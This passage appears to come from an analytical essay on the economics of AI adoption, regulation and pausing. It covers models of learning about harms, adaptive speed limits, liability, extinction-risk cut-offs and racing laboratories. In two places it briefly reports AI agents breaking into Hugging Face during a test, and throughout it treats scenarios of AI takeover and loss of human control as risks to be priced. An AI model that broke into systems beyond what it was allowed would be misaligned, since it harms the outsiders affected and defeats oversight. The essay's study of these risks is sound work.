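The result reverses when the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output. A sector stuck with the technology then still produces a net benefit, and society should adopt sooner when growth is faster. Even with large damage, faster growth can speed up adoption for a while, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one more quickly. The model's discount rate also stays fixed however fast the economy grows, because the model assumes people are indifferent to risk. In the Ramsey formula, faster growth raises the discount rate, which could weaken the effect.

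### Why adoption speeds up late

Sectors that could suffer the least damage should adopt the new technology first. The table uses the same numbers, with growth of 3% and the quality gap held at 1.2, and assumes that potential damage is spread evenly across sectors from 1 to 5 times the new technology's output.

| Belief that a disaster is coming | Highest damage at which a sector should adopt | Share of sectors that should adopt |
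|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 6% |
| 5% | 1.92 | 23% |
| 2.5% | 3.25 | 56% |
| 1.25% | 5.92 | 100% |

Each step down the table takes about seven quiet years. The first step adds 17% of sectors and the next adds 33%. Expected damage is the believed probability of harm multiplied by the potential damage, so halving a small probability lets in sectors with much larger potential damage.

Adoption is slower still in Acemoglu and Lensman's own illustration. They assume an initial 20% probability of disaster, a hazard rate of 5% a year and two technologies of equal quality. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The second figure depends heavily on the 4% discount rate, because with 3.8% growth the present value of permanent damage is 500 times the first year's damage, compared with 71 times at 2.6%. A 5% discount rate would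 cut the 500 to 83. The illustration is therefore better evidence that faster growth delays adoption than of how long the delay would be.

### Harms that only use reveals

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Joshua Gans instead assumes that a harm can be discovered only if people are using the technology. If AI is harmful and half of its possible users adopt it, there is a 50% chance that the harm is discovered in the first period.

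The country with the AI tool would then learn nothing by waiting a year. But if a pilot in a tenth of the country would show whether the tool was good, running one would have an expected payoff of about 6.7, even if the pilot areas could never remove a bad tool. That is far better than installing the tool everywhere or waiting.

Gans compares adoption with what a planner would choose if no learning were possible:

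| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if AI looks worthwhile at the start, faster if it does not |
| By waiting | No change | Slower if AI looks worthwhile at the start, no change if it does not |

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, the planner adopts AI only if the chance of harm is below a third. If use reveals the harm and adoption is reversible, the planner adopts it fully at any chance up to about 49%, because one bad period is a price worth paying for the information. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft would put this at 90%, but one of its signs doesn't follow from the draft's own payoffs.)

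If adoption is irreversible, being able to learn about harms can either lower or raise the best initial level of adoption. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 25% would adopt fully without learning, but would start at 78% adoption with it. At a 35% chance of harm, the planner would adopt nothing without learning, but would start at 46% with it.

Changing one narrow assumption therefore reverses Acemoglu and Lensman's advice. In their model, the speed of learning, λ, is the same whether every sector uses the technology or none does, whereas Gans makes learning depend on use. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their assumption partly for simplicity, and they accept that society might learn something from early adoption in a few sectors. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, presents Gans's result as a reason to speed up adoption, but that holds in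 general only if adoption is reversible.

### Misuse, accidents and jobs

Laboratories can learn a good deal about misuse before release by testing whether a model will write working malware or explain how to make a weapon, and these tests improve with time. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption therefore fits misuse reasonably well. So does irreversibility, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It is harder to predict what criminals will do with a model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release.

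Accidents fall between the harms we can learn about by waiting and those we learn about by using AI. Governments already require tests of drugs and building materials before people use them, and Gans thinks such tests work when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside it. That isn't always true of AI. The sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor describe did well in its maker's tests and badly in hospitals. A trial in a few hospitals would have shown this, which is a reason to use a new tool on a small scale first instead of waiting or adopting it rapidly.

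Gans's assumption fits harms to jobs best. Economic Policy's *AI harms and adoption* lists worker replacement as a harm that is hard to assess without deployment. A laboratory can measure how much of a clerk's work a model can do, but the effect on employment depends on how employers, customers and other workers respond. Gans gives a similar example from education, where generative AI may at first make assessment harder and discourage students but later give them new ways to learn. Such effects take time to appear however many people use the technology, so learning about them requires both use and waiting.

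Governments can soften some harms after they appear, for example with unemployment benefits and retraining. If society can learn about harms only by using the technology, and can reverse adoption, such policies weaken the case for adopting quickly to learn, because discovering a harm early is less valuable.

A country can also learn by watching others. If Canada delays an AI tool while American firms adopt it, Canada can learn about the tool's harms from their experience. Gans notes that each country therefore has a reason to let others go first, and that there will probably be too little experimenting.

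### An adaptive speed limit

Most harms involve both kinds of learning, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In each period, a company chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology, and it can hold or raise that level but never lower it. The company and its regulator both learn as the level rises and as time passes, and the company learns at least as much as the regulator. The company gives harm less weight than society does, or gains more from success.

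Koh and Sanguanmoo's preferred policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum level for each period and holds or raises it as its own evidence changes. Below the maximum, the company pays no tax and chooses its own level. Unlike a road speed limit, the rule caps the level reached by a given date, so a company that had gone slowly could catch up in one jump.

The regulator sets the maximum by working out how far it would take the technology at each date if it ran the company itself. Suppose this gives a limit of level 2 this year and level 4 next year, with the limit staying at 2 if the regulator's tests find a problem. A company that found the problem before the regulator did might stop at 1.

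Their first theorem is that no other set of taxes and rules in the model gives society a better worst-case result, across every way the company might learn and every degree to which it might undervalue harm. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can't improve on its own plan. If the company knows more and stays below the limit, society benefits, because a company that cares less about harm than society does would hold back only for a reason society would share.

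The second theorem is that, among the policies with the best guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would always want to keep. For example, a regulator might reward the company for reaching the limit. The reward would discourage the company from stopping when it saw bad news, so the regulator would later want to withdraw it, and a company that expected this might change its plans. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for a finite number of technology levels.

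The regulator must be able to observe the technology's level at each date, gather its own evidence of harm at that level, and stop the company at the limit, but it doesn't need to know what the company believes or how much it earns. The guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's evidence. If the regulator learns little, it may keep the limit too low for years or raise it because of falsely reassuring evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator and the company start with the same belief about the danger, which fits the debate over AI poorly.

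A slower pace also gives people time to make the technology safer, for instance through safety research or new laws. Both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time and is less likely to do so at higher levels.

### Taxes, liability and caps

Economists usually propose taxing harms to outsiders. In the first example, with growth of 3%, society would wait six years before adopting. If the company in that sector would bear only two thirds of the damage (1 instead of 1.5), it would adopt after about 14 months. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a regulator can correct this with a yearly tax equal to the expected damage that the company ignores. At a 10% belief in disaster, the tax would be 0.15, most of the 0.2 gain.

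The right tax differs by sector, and a single rate can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Under any uniform tax, the platforms would still be among the first to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a government could instead bar the sectors with the most potential for harm from adopting the technology until a set date and leave the others free. They prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind always does better than no regulation.

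Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works well if developers and society agree about the risks, and badly if developers are more optimistic. Suppose a developer can earn 10 by releasing a model, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that the model causes 200 in harm. The regulator expects a loss of 20 and would prefer no release. If the developer puts the chance at 2%, it expects to pay 4 and releases the model. Even if it agreed with the regulator, it might have only 50 to pay with, so it would expect to pay 5 and would still release the model.

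A tax of 20 paid in advance would stop this release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax works less well for controlling the size of a trial. An optimistic developer expects more from a successful trial, so it runs one that is too big. To correct this, the regulator would have to base the tax on the developer's own beliefs, and the developer could then lower its tax by claiming to be more worried than it is.

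They recommend that the regulator cap the number of users in the first period, then approve or withdraw the model based on the results. This works even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs or whether the developer could pay for the damage. But they measure welfare by society's beliefs about the risks, so if the developer's beliefs are right instead, the cap blocks useful releases. They also treat an irreversible release as a case in which the future has no weight, so a trial has no value and the regulator either allows or forbids the release. Gans, who gives the future weight, finds that a partial release can still be worthwhile.

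An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), instead found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap. Small changes to a model evidently change how these policies rank, so the ranking is less settled than any one paper suggests.

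The argument for caps is stronger when nobody knows how companies learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a company that learns privately as it does research. In the worst case, each month without a disaster makes the company just confident enough to continue, when stopping would be better for society on the same evidence. A tax on each unit of research doesn't reliably prevent this, and they find that the losses to society can be unlimited. They propose an upfront fee, no further tax, and a hard limit on research that changes only as the regulator learns.

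Liability still has advantages. Guerreiro and colleagues think it works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risks, and courts can trace harm to the model that caused it. A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for problems the regulator hasn't thought of.

### From adoption to research

Most of these models concern adoption. Gans treats the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter as a call to pause adoption, but people could have kept using GPT-4, and learning from it, during the pause the letter proposed. His argument is therefore much stronger against keeping existing AI out of offices and schools than against pausing work on its successor. Gans's *Economic Policy* article on harms and adoption extends the conclusion to slowing research, which his model doesn't cover.

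Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues for small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. A school can test a chatbot in a few classrooms, but it is less clear what a small experiment would be in frontier research, because a company has to build the whole model before anyone can try it on a few people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. With harms like this, the experiment itself endangers outsiders, and the damage may not be reversible.

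Acemoglu and Lensman take the new technology's growth rate as given, so their model does not include decisions about research. In the model, society waits nearly eight years to adopt a technology that grows by 4% a year and six years to adopt one that grows by 3%. This suggests that if slower research lowered the growth rate, society could safely adopt existing AI sooner. The result applies only where the potential damage exceeds the benefits, and it does not show that people would be better off overall, because the gains would grow more slowly too.

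Irreversibility applies to research too, because a laboratory can delete a model but its researchers still know how to build another. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume in both papers that a company can never reduce its technology level, and in the 2024 paper they compare research to learning how to build a bomb. The option value of waiting could therefore be high if people learn something while they wait.

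It is uncertain how much people would learn from a research pause. Amodei doubts that they would have learned much from one in 2023. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 letter was premature, because people have learned a great deal from further scaling and it has done no significant harm. (They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.) However, OpenAI's 11-day pause is modest evidence that laboratories can learn from pausing. The company found and fixed its security holes without needing a more capable model, by putting people and computing power to work on the problem. Laboratories would probably learn much less from a pause if they did no safety research during it.

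The adaptive speed limit carries over most directly to frontier research, because it can cap development as easily as deployment. A regulator would need a hard-to-game measure of how advanced a model is, and the candidates so far have weaknesses. Perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining, and a limit on training compute would miss gains from better algorithms.

The regulator would also need tests of one model to reveal something about the next. If dangerous abilities emerge gradually, the regulator can raise the limit a step at a time and stop when it sees warning signs. If they emerge suddenly, every test could look reassuring until a company builds a model that has them.

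## Growth weighed against catastrophic risk

Tests, trials and gradual limits help with harms that people survive and can learn from. They help much less with a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ends human control over AI, so society has to decide beforehand how much of that risk to accept. Economists describe the danger with a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance that the catastrophe has happened by then is

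*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe in one month rules out one in later months. The 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover in the AI Futures Project's example corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. When the danger is this high, a safety measure that halves the hazard lowers the probability by only a third, to 50%. Halving the hazard again lowers it to 29%.

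### How much risk growth could justify

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Jones, an economist at Stanford, works through two models in the 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. He starts with an AI that raises consumption by about 10% for each year that society runs it, and that has a yearly hazard δ of killing everyone. Society should keep running it as long as

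δ × *v* < *g*

where *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6. If the hazard is 1% a year, another year of AI costs lives worth 6% of consumption and brings growth worth 10%, so society continues. If the hazard is 2%, the cost is 12%, and society should never start.

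As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and a year of life more, so *v* rises. At a 1% hazard, society should stop running the AI when *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, the η in the Ramsey formula. If risk aversion is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and society runs the AI for 40 years. By then people consume 55 times as much, but society has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, and society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones made up the hazards of 1% and 2% for illustration.

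His other model has a single decision. Society can adopt an AI that raises growth permanently, but there is a one-off chance that it kills everyone immediately. The highest chance worth accepting is

cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI, if people survive)

With risk aversion at 2, Jones's assumptions give a welfare of 325 without AI, when consumption grows by 2% a year, and 342 with AI, when it grows by 10%. The cut-off risk is therefore 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%, because wellbeing approaches a maximum as people get richer. With risk aversion at 1 or below, wellbeing has no maximum, so infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain death, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

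The cut-offs rise sharply if AI also lengthens life. Jones supposes that it halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth and risk aversion at 2, welfare rises to 458 and the cut-off to 29%. The cut-off rises because the model treats death from extinction and ordinary death alike, and because extra years of life don't lose value as extra dollars do.

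| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Giving future generations more weight lowers the cut-off for acceptable extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, because extinction then destroys more value. If AI also lengthens lives, the extra weight raises the cut-off. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, Jones's cut-off rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure comes from a discount rate barely above the level at which total welfare would become infinite, so it is a poor guide to policy.

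Jones compares adopting AI with never having it, whereas a pause only postpones it. A high cut-off for acceptable risk therefore doesn't mean that society should hurry. His assumptions can also be used to evaluate a delay. With 10% growth, risk aversion of 2 and a 4% chance of extinction, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but waiting a year is better still if the wait lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would also double life expectancy, the reduction would have to be more than about 0.58 points.

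An Effective Altruism Forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extends the model to decisions about pausing. Its writer later found an error in the code that produced the pause results, and the corrected results support a pause in some cases where the original results did not.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse and would set lower cut-offs. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) reaches a similar range with a different method. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish decision-makers should be willing to gamble more.

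### What to spend on lowering the risk

Jones examined the cost of making AI safer in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). The value of life in his earlier paper, about $10 million, implies that removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption. Spread over ten years, that would be a quarter of each person's consumption.

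This is the most that people should pay for a programme certain to work. It overstates what they would pay in practice, because each dollar they gave up would hurt more than the last. Still, a programme that cost 1% of consumption for ten years would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by much less than a tenth of a percentage point. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial spending on safety research, and that the world now spends too little.

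Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. If it removes almost none, even a very high value of life cannot justify the spending.

### When standing still is dangerous

Jones compares developing AI with a world that has no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that the world already has dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, so people would remain exposed to them even if they stopped inventing.

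Their argument depends on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up the longer a society stays at a given level of technology, as with living near an unstable dam. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, as with switching on a new kind of reactor for the first time.

Suppose a society must pass through three levels of technology to reach safety and spends 20 years at each. The state risk, meaning the risk of catastrophe from remaining at a level, is 0.1% a year at the first level, 0.5% at the second and 0.1% at the third. The cumulative hazard is 0.14, which gives a 13% chance of catastrophe. A society that moved twice as fast would spend 10 years at each level and face a 7% chance. One that stopped permanently at the first level would avoid the dangerous second level, but its cumulative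 hazard would reach 0.14 after 140 years and keep rising.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove more generally that if the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed of technological progress. If it does, moving through every level of technology faster lowers the total risk, even if the hazard rate rises at first.

They also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. Rich societies lose less wellbeing by giving up a dollar of consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so a sensible government would spend more on safety as its country got richer. The hazard would rise and then fall, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model, the hazard falls fast enough to give civilisation any chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion is above 1.

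Faster technological progress can have only a small effect on the chance of long-term survival. In one simulation, where the hazard today is 0.1% a year and civilisation has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Some of the parameters were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the simulation is an illustration, not a forecast.

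Step risk is the chance of catastrophe that comes with each advance. If that chance is fixed, speeding up only brings the same dangers forward, while stopping for good would avoid the later ones. If the chance also depends on how much a society rushes the step, faster progress can raise the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), state that speeding up raises step risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

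Suppose that the next stretch of progress at today's pace carries a cumulative hazard of 0.04 from state risk and 0.01 from step risk, and that doubling the pace halves the state risk and doubles the step risk. Twice today's pace is then safest, with a total hazard of 0.04 instead of 0.05. If the two starting hazards were swapped, half of today's pace would be safest. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth "is typically positive and may easily be high".

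Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is hard to apply to a pause in frontier AI because it concerns technology as a whole. A pause slows one technology, while vaccines, disease monitoring and computer security can keep improving. They accept that supporting protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones may work better than changing the speed of all technology. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time at a pace no one can speed up. Accelerating the risky technology enough then makes catastrophe certain, even though survival was possible at the original speed.

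The writer Wei Dai argues that slower growth would give AI safety research time to catch up, because a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one and attracts less effort. A reader raises this argument in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft of a paper.

The case for a pause also depends on the size of existing risks. If the world's other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, and advanced AI would remove them all, a one-year pause would add about 0.1 percentage points of exposure to them. A pause could more than offset this if it reduced the risk from advanced AI by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. The ongoing risk from AI models already in use could be much larger than 0.1% a year, and a pause would prolong that as well.

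### People who would die waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes a harm from delay that output figures leave out. If superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, everyone who died during a pause would lose the chance to be cured. He compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and considers only what would be best for people already alive.

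Suppose that superintelligence would give each person 400 more years of life if it went well, and that launching it now would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. Launching now would then give each person 320 more years on average. If 1% of people would die during a year's wait, waiting is better for the average person only if the risk falls by more than about 0.56 percentage points in that year. For someone with a 10% chance of dying that year, the risk would have to fall by about 8.6 points.

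These invented numbers leave out much of what Bostrom includes, such as discounting, better quality of life and the declining value of very long lives. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off, who here are mostly people with little time left, makes the best launch date even earlier.

In many of Bostrom's cases, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In a model with several phases, he finds that a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter relied on a similar idea.

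The main objection is to counting only people who are already alive, since extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might come later. Someone who gives those lives much weight would wait for even quite small reductions in risk, because the future at stake is so long. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the case where future lives count too, but left it out to keep the paper from growing. A reply in the paper's online comments, apparently his, adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The paper therefore addresses the best timing under that assumption, and people who cite it as a case for speed need to defend the assumption.

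Even people alive now care about more than their own lifespans. In the same comments, one person replies that parents who want their children to have happy lives would prefer a later launch, while people who want their own parents to live longer would prefer an earlier one.

Maximizing expected lifespan can also favor extreme gambles. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about expected lifespan would accept up to a 90% chance of death for a 10% chance of living 400 years. Few people would take that gamble, and fewer would take it on everyone else's behalf. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and he counts Bostrom's paper as part of that case.

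Bostrom's cost of delay is also large only if new treatments are waiting for better models, and not for clinical trials, regulators and hospitals.

### A ceiling and a deadline

The AI Futures Project would cap the monthly risk that each company may run, but a country that slows down too much may lose its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline for progress. Gan again models the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows each advance to arrive up to 12 months late. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

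Both state risk and step risk rise as models improve, and safety research lowers both. Its findings accumulate, so what researchers learn this month also makes next year's models safer. Without any safety research, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe 94% likely within the first month. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.

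The time this takes depends on how productive safety research is. At the productivity Gan assumes, a laboratory that put all its compute into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research were half as productive, the same laboratory would need about 34 months and miss the deadline. No rule can meet both commitments if productivity is below 57% of the assumed level.

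Gan's solution is for the laboratory to learn first and then repeat the development path it would have followed anyway:

1. For 12 months the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and does not improve its models.
2. Its compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much.
3. It then resumes development with the same amount of research compute, month by month, that it would have used at full speed. This was half its compute originally, but is now only an eighth.
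4. The other seven eighths go to safety research until the laboratory reaches the final model in month 30.

Every advance arrives exactly a year late, so the laboratory meets the deadline. It also stays under the ceiling if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. If safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive, Gan cannot say whether some other plan would work.

At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% assumes the higher productivity, and full speed would be even more dangerous with weaker safety research. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months.

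If better evidence made the regulator confident that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory could learn for only 7.5 months and then give about 21% of its compute to development, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This would reduce five-year services by 4.1%, much less than under the original plan, and still leave a risk of about 8%. The regulator could instead keep the original plan, and the higher productivity would cut the risk to 2%.

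The ceiling alone limits risk less than it seems to. A company group with a hazard at the ceiling of 0.049 a month for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, about the same as at full speed. The plan has a much lower chance because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end.

### Where the plan breaks down

Learning first works only if lessons from early models apply to later ones. If half of those lessons became useless as models improved, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. Under Gan's basic assumptions, a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half the knowledge is lost and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start is month nine, and the pause cuts the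 risk only to 27%.

If a pause starts late, risk may still exceed a monthly limit, because nothing learned in month nine can undo the risk a laboratory took in month eight. A regulator who has promised to enforce such a limit might therefore choose a different date for the pause than one who cares only about total risk.

In Gan's model, if safety research achieved nothing, slowing down by limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer at each dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, because early models are fairly safe and the laboratory would resume with more compute and pass through the later levels faster. This result assumes that step risk rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn it might, the rapid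 catch-up could cancel the reduction in risk.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan had no data on how much risk safety research removes. He worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict limits on risk could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve this. For that to hold, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. After a year 36% is left, which cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds about 0.02, bringing the total to 0.51, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

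The risks in Gan's results therefore combine judgements from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example with his own assumptions. His other papers, including the one on where to take compute for safety research, use the same scenario, so agreement among the papers is not evidence that the risks are right. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), about racing companies, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), about countries, both describe the numbers as a scenario and not as estimates. The paper on countries treats 75% as the top of a range and also reports results for 25%.

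Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. His productivity thresholds stay the same at lower risks only because he lowers the ceiling along with the hazard. If the chance at full speed were 25% and the ceiling stayed at 0.049, the minimum productivity would fall from 57% to about 35% of the assumed level.

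If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the year of learning followed by development would deprive customers of 43% of five-year services instead of 13%, since they would get nothing for four of the five years.

Jones's cut-offs give a rough idea of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though they apply to extinction and Gan's figures are for loss of control. With risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, an 8% risk is too high if AI only makes people richer, but well within the cut-off if it also doubles their lifespan. At a 2% risk, AI is worth adopting even if it doesn't lengthen lives, although the decision is very close with risk aversion of 3. The 75% risk at full speed exceeds every cut-off in Jones's table except the one for infinite consumption with risk aversion of about 1.

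### What the models omit

Jones leaves out safety research, so the risk in his model is fixed and waiting cannot lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include spending on safety, but a single planner chooses it for all of civilisation. Competing companies and countries might spend much less. Bostrom leaves out people who are not yet born. Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, that outside assessors can measure a hazard nobody has observed, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. His model represents the rival only as a date, so the rival cannot respond to the slowdown. None of these calculations includes Acemoglu and Lensman's central concern, that people may learn about a technology's harms before they adopt it.

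None of the models includes co-invention, the work firms do to adapt to a general purpose technology, which produces most of its gains. In Jones's model, growth jumps to 10% as soon as society adopts AI. If firms needed ten years to reorganise first, the gains would come later but the risk would still come immediately. With risk aversion at 2 and no change in lifespan, the cut-off for acceptable risk would fall from 4.9% to about 3.3%.

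Gan assumes that customers benefit from a better AI model as soon as it arrives, and that the value of their services depends only on the model's quality and their share of compute. For firms that aren't yet using all the capability of current models, a year's delay to better ones might cost less than he calculates. But 30 months without AI services would probably cost much more, because firms that had redesigned their work around AI would have to undo the changes, and others would have no reason to start.

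Losing customers could also slow safety research. Gan assumes that half of a laboratory's normal progress on safety needs no dedicated compute, such as what it learns by studying its models in use. In his plan, this half continues while customers have no access. If it stopped, the plan would need safety research to be about 85% as productive as he assumes, instead of 69%.

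## Competition between AI laboratories

In Gan's plan for learning first and developing later, a single laboratory follows a regulator's instructions. In practice, laboratories compete, and each sets its pace partly by what it expects the others to do. Competition makes research too fast because part of a laboratory's profit comes from taking business from rivals. This works against the effect of spillovers, the benefits to others that a laboratory isn't paid for, which make research too slow. Economists were debating which effect is stronger long before anyone proposed slowing AI.

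### Spillovers against business stealing

*A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, 1992) includes two opposing effects on how much research companies do. A company that invents a better product takes over the market until someone invents a better one. The company ignores the profits that the previous leader loses, which encourages too much research, and the benefit to later inventors who build on its product, which encourages too little.

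Suppose the leading AI model produces 100 a year of value and its maker keeps 30. A rival could release a model that is 10% better, take the whole market and earn 33 a year. Society would gain 10 a year permanently, because later models would build on this one. At a 5% discount rate, that gain is worth 200. If the rival expects to lead for only two years on average, its earnings are worth 60 to it, so it would not spend 100 on the model even though society would gain more than that. If it expects to lead for ten years, its earnings are worth 220, and it might spend 210 on a model worth 200 to society. Overspending is more likely when the improvement is small. A model that is 3% better is worth 60 to society, but a rival that expected to lead for three years would pay up to about 80 for it.

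Jones, who later wrote *The AI Dilemma*, and John Williams calculated in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998) that the best level of American research spending was at least two to four times the actual level. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000) added business stealing and duplication, in which several companies pay for the same discovery. Jones and Williams still found too little research in most cases, except when heavy duplication was combined with high interest rates.

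Both papers average over all kinds of research, and frontier AI research probably involves more duplication than most, since several laboratories train similar models at the same time. Neither paper includes a risk of catastrophe. They support a presumption that society loses something when research slows, so the case for slowing has to rest mainly on the harm it prevents.

### Three laboratories and one catastrophe

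*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds that harm to a race between three laboratories, in the same scenario of an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its compute to safety and chooses a fixed share for capability research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Without a catastrophe, each has a business worth 1, and one also wins a prize worth 3 for leading the market. A laboratory that arrives a year before two tied rivals raises its chance of the prize from a third to 55%.

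Delaying by another month lowers a laboratory's expected value by 0.25% through discounting and by about 2.5% through worse odds of winning, or about 2.75% in all. It also gives safety researchers more time, which reduces the cumulative hazard. But each laboratory's models produce only a third of the industry's hazard, so a cut in the hazard from its own models protects it only a third as much as an equal cut across all three. It will accept the delay only if the cumulative hazard on its own path falls by at least three times 0.0275, or about 0.083. If all three delayed together, nobody's odds would change, and a fall of 0.0025 on each path would be enough.

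The table shows what happens with and without each of these two distortions.

| Situation | Hazard cut needed to justify a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it causes, but still races for the prize | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
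| No reward for arriving early, but each counts a third of its hazard | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
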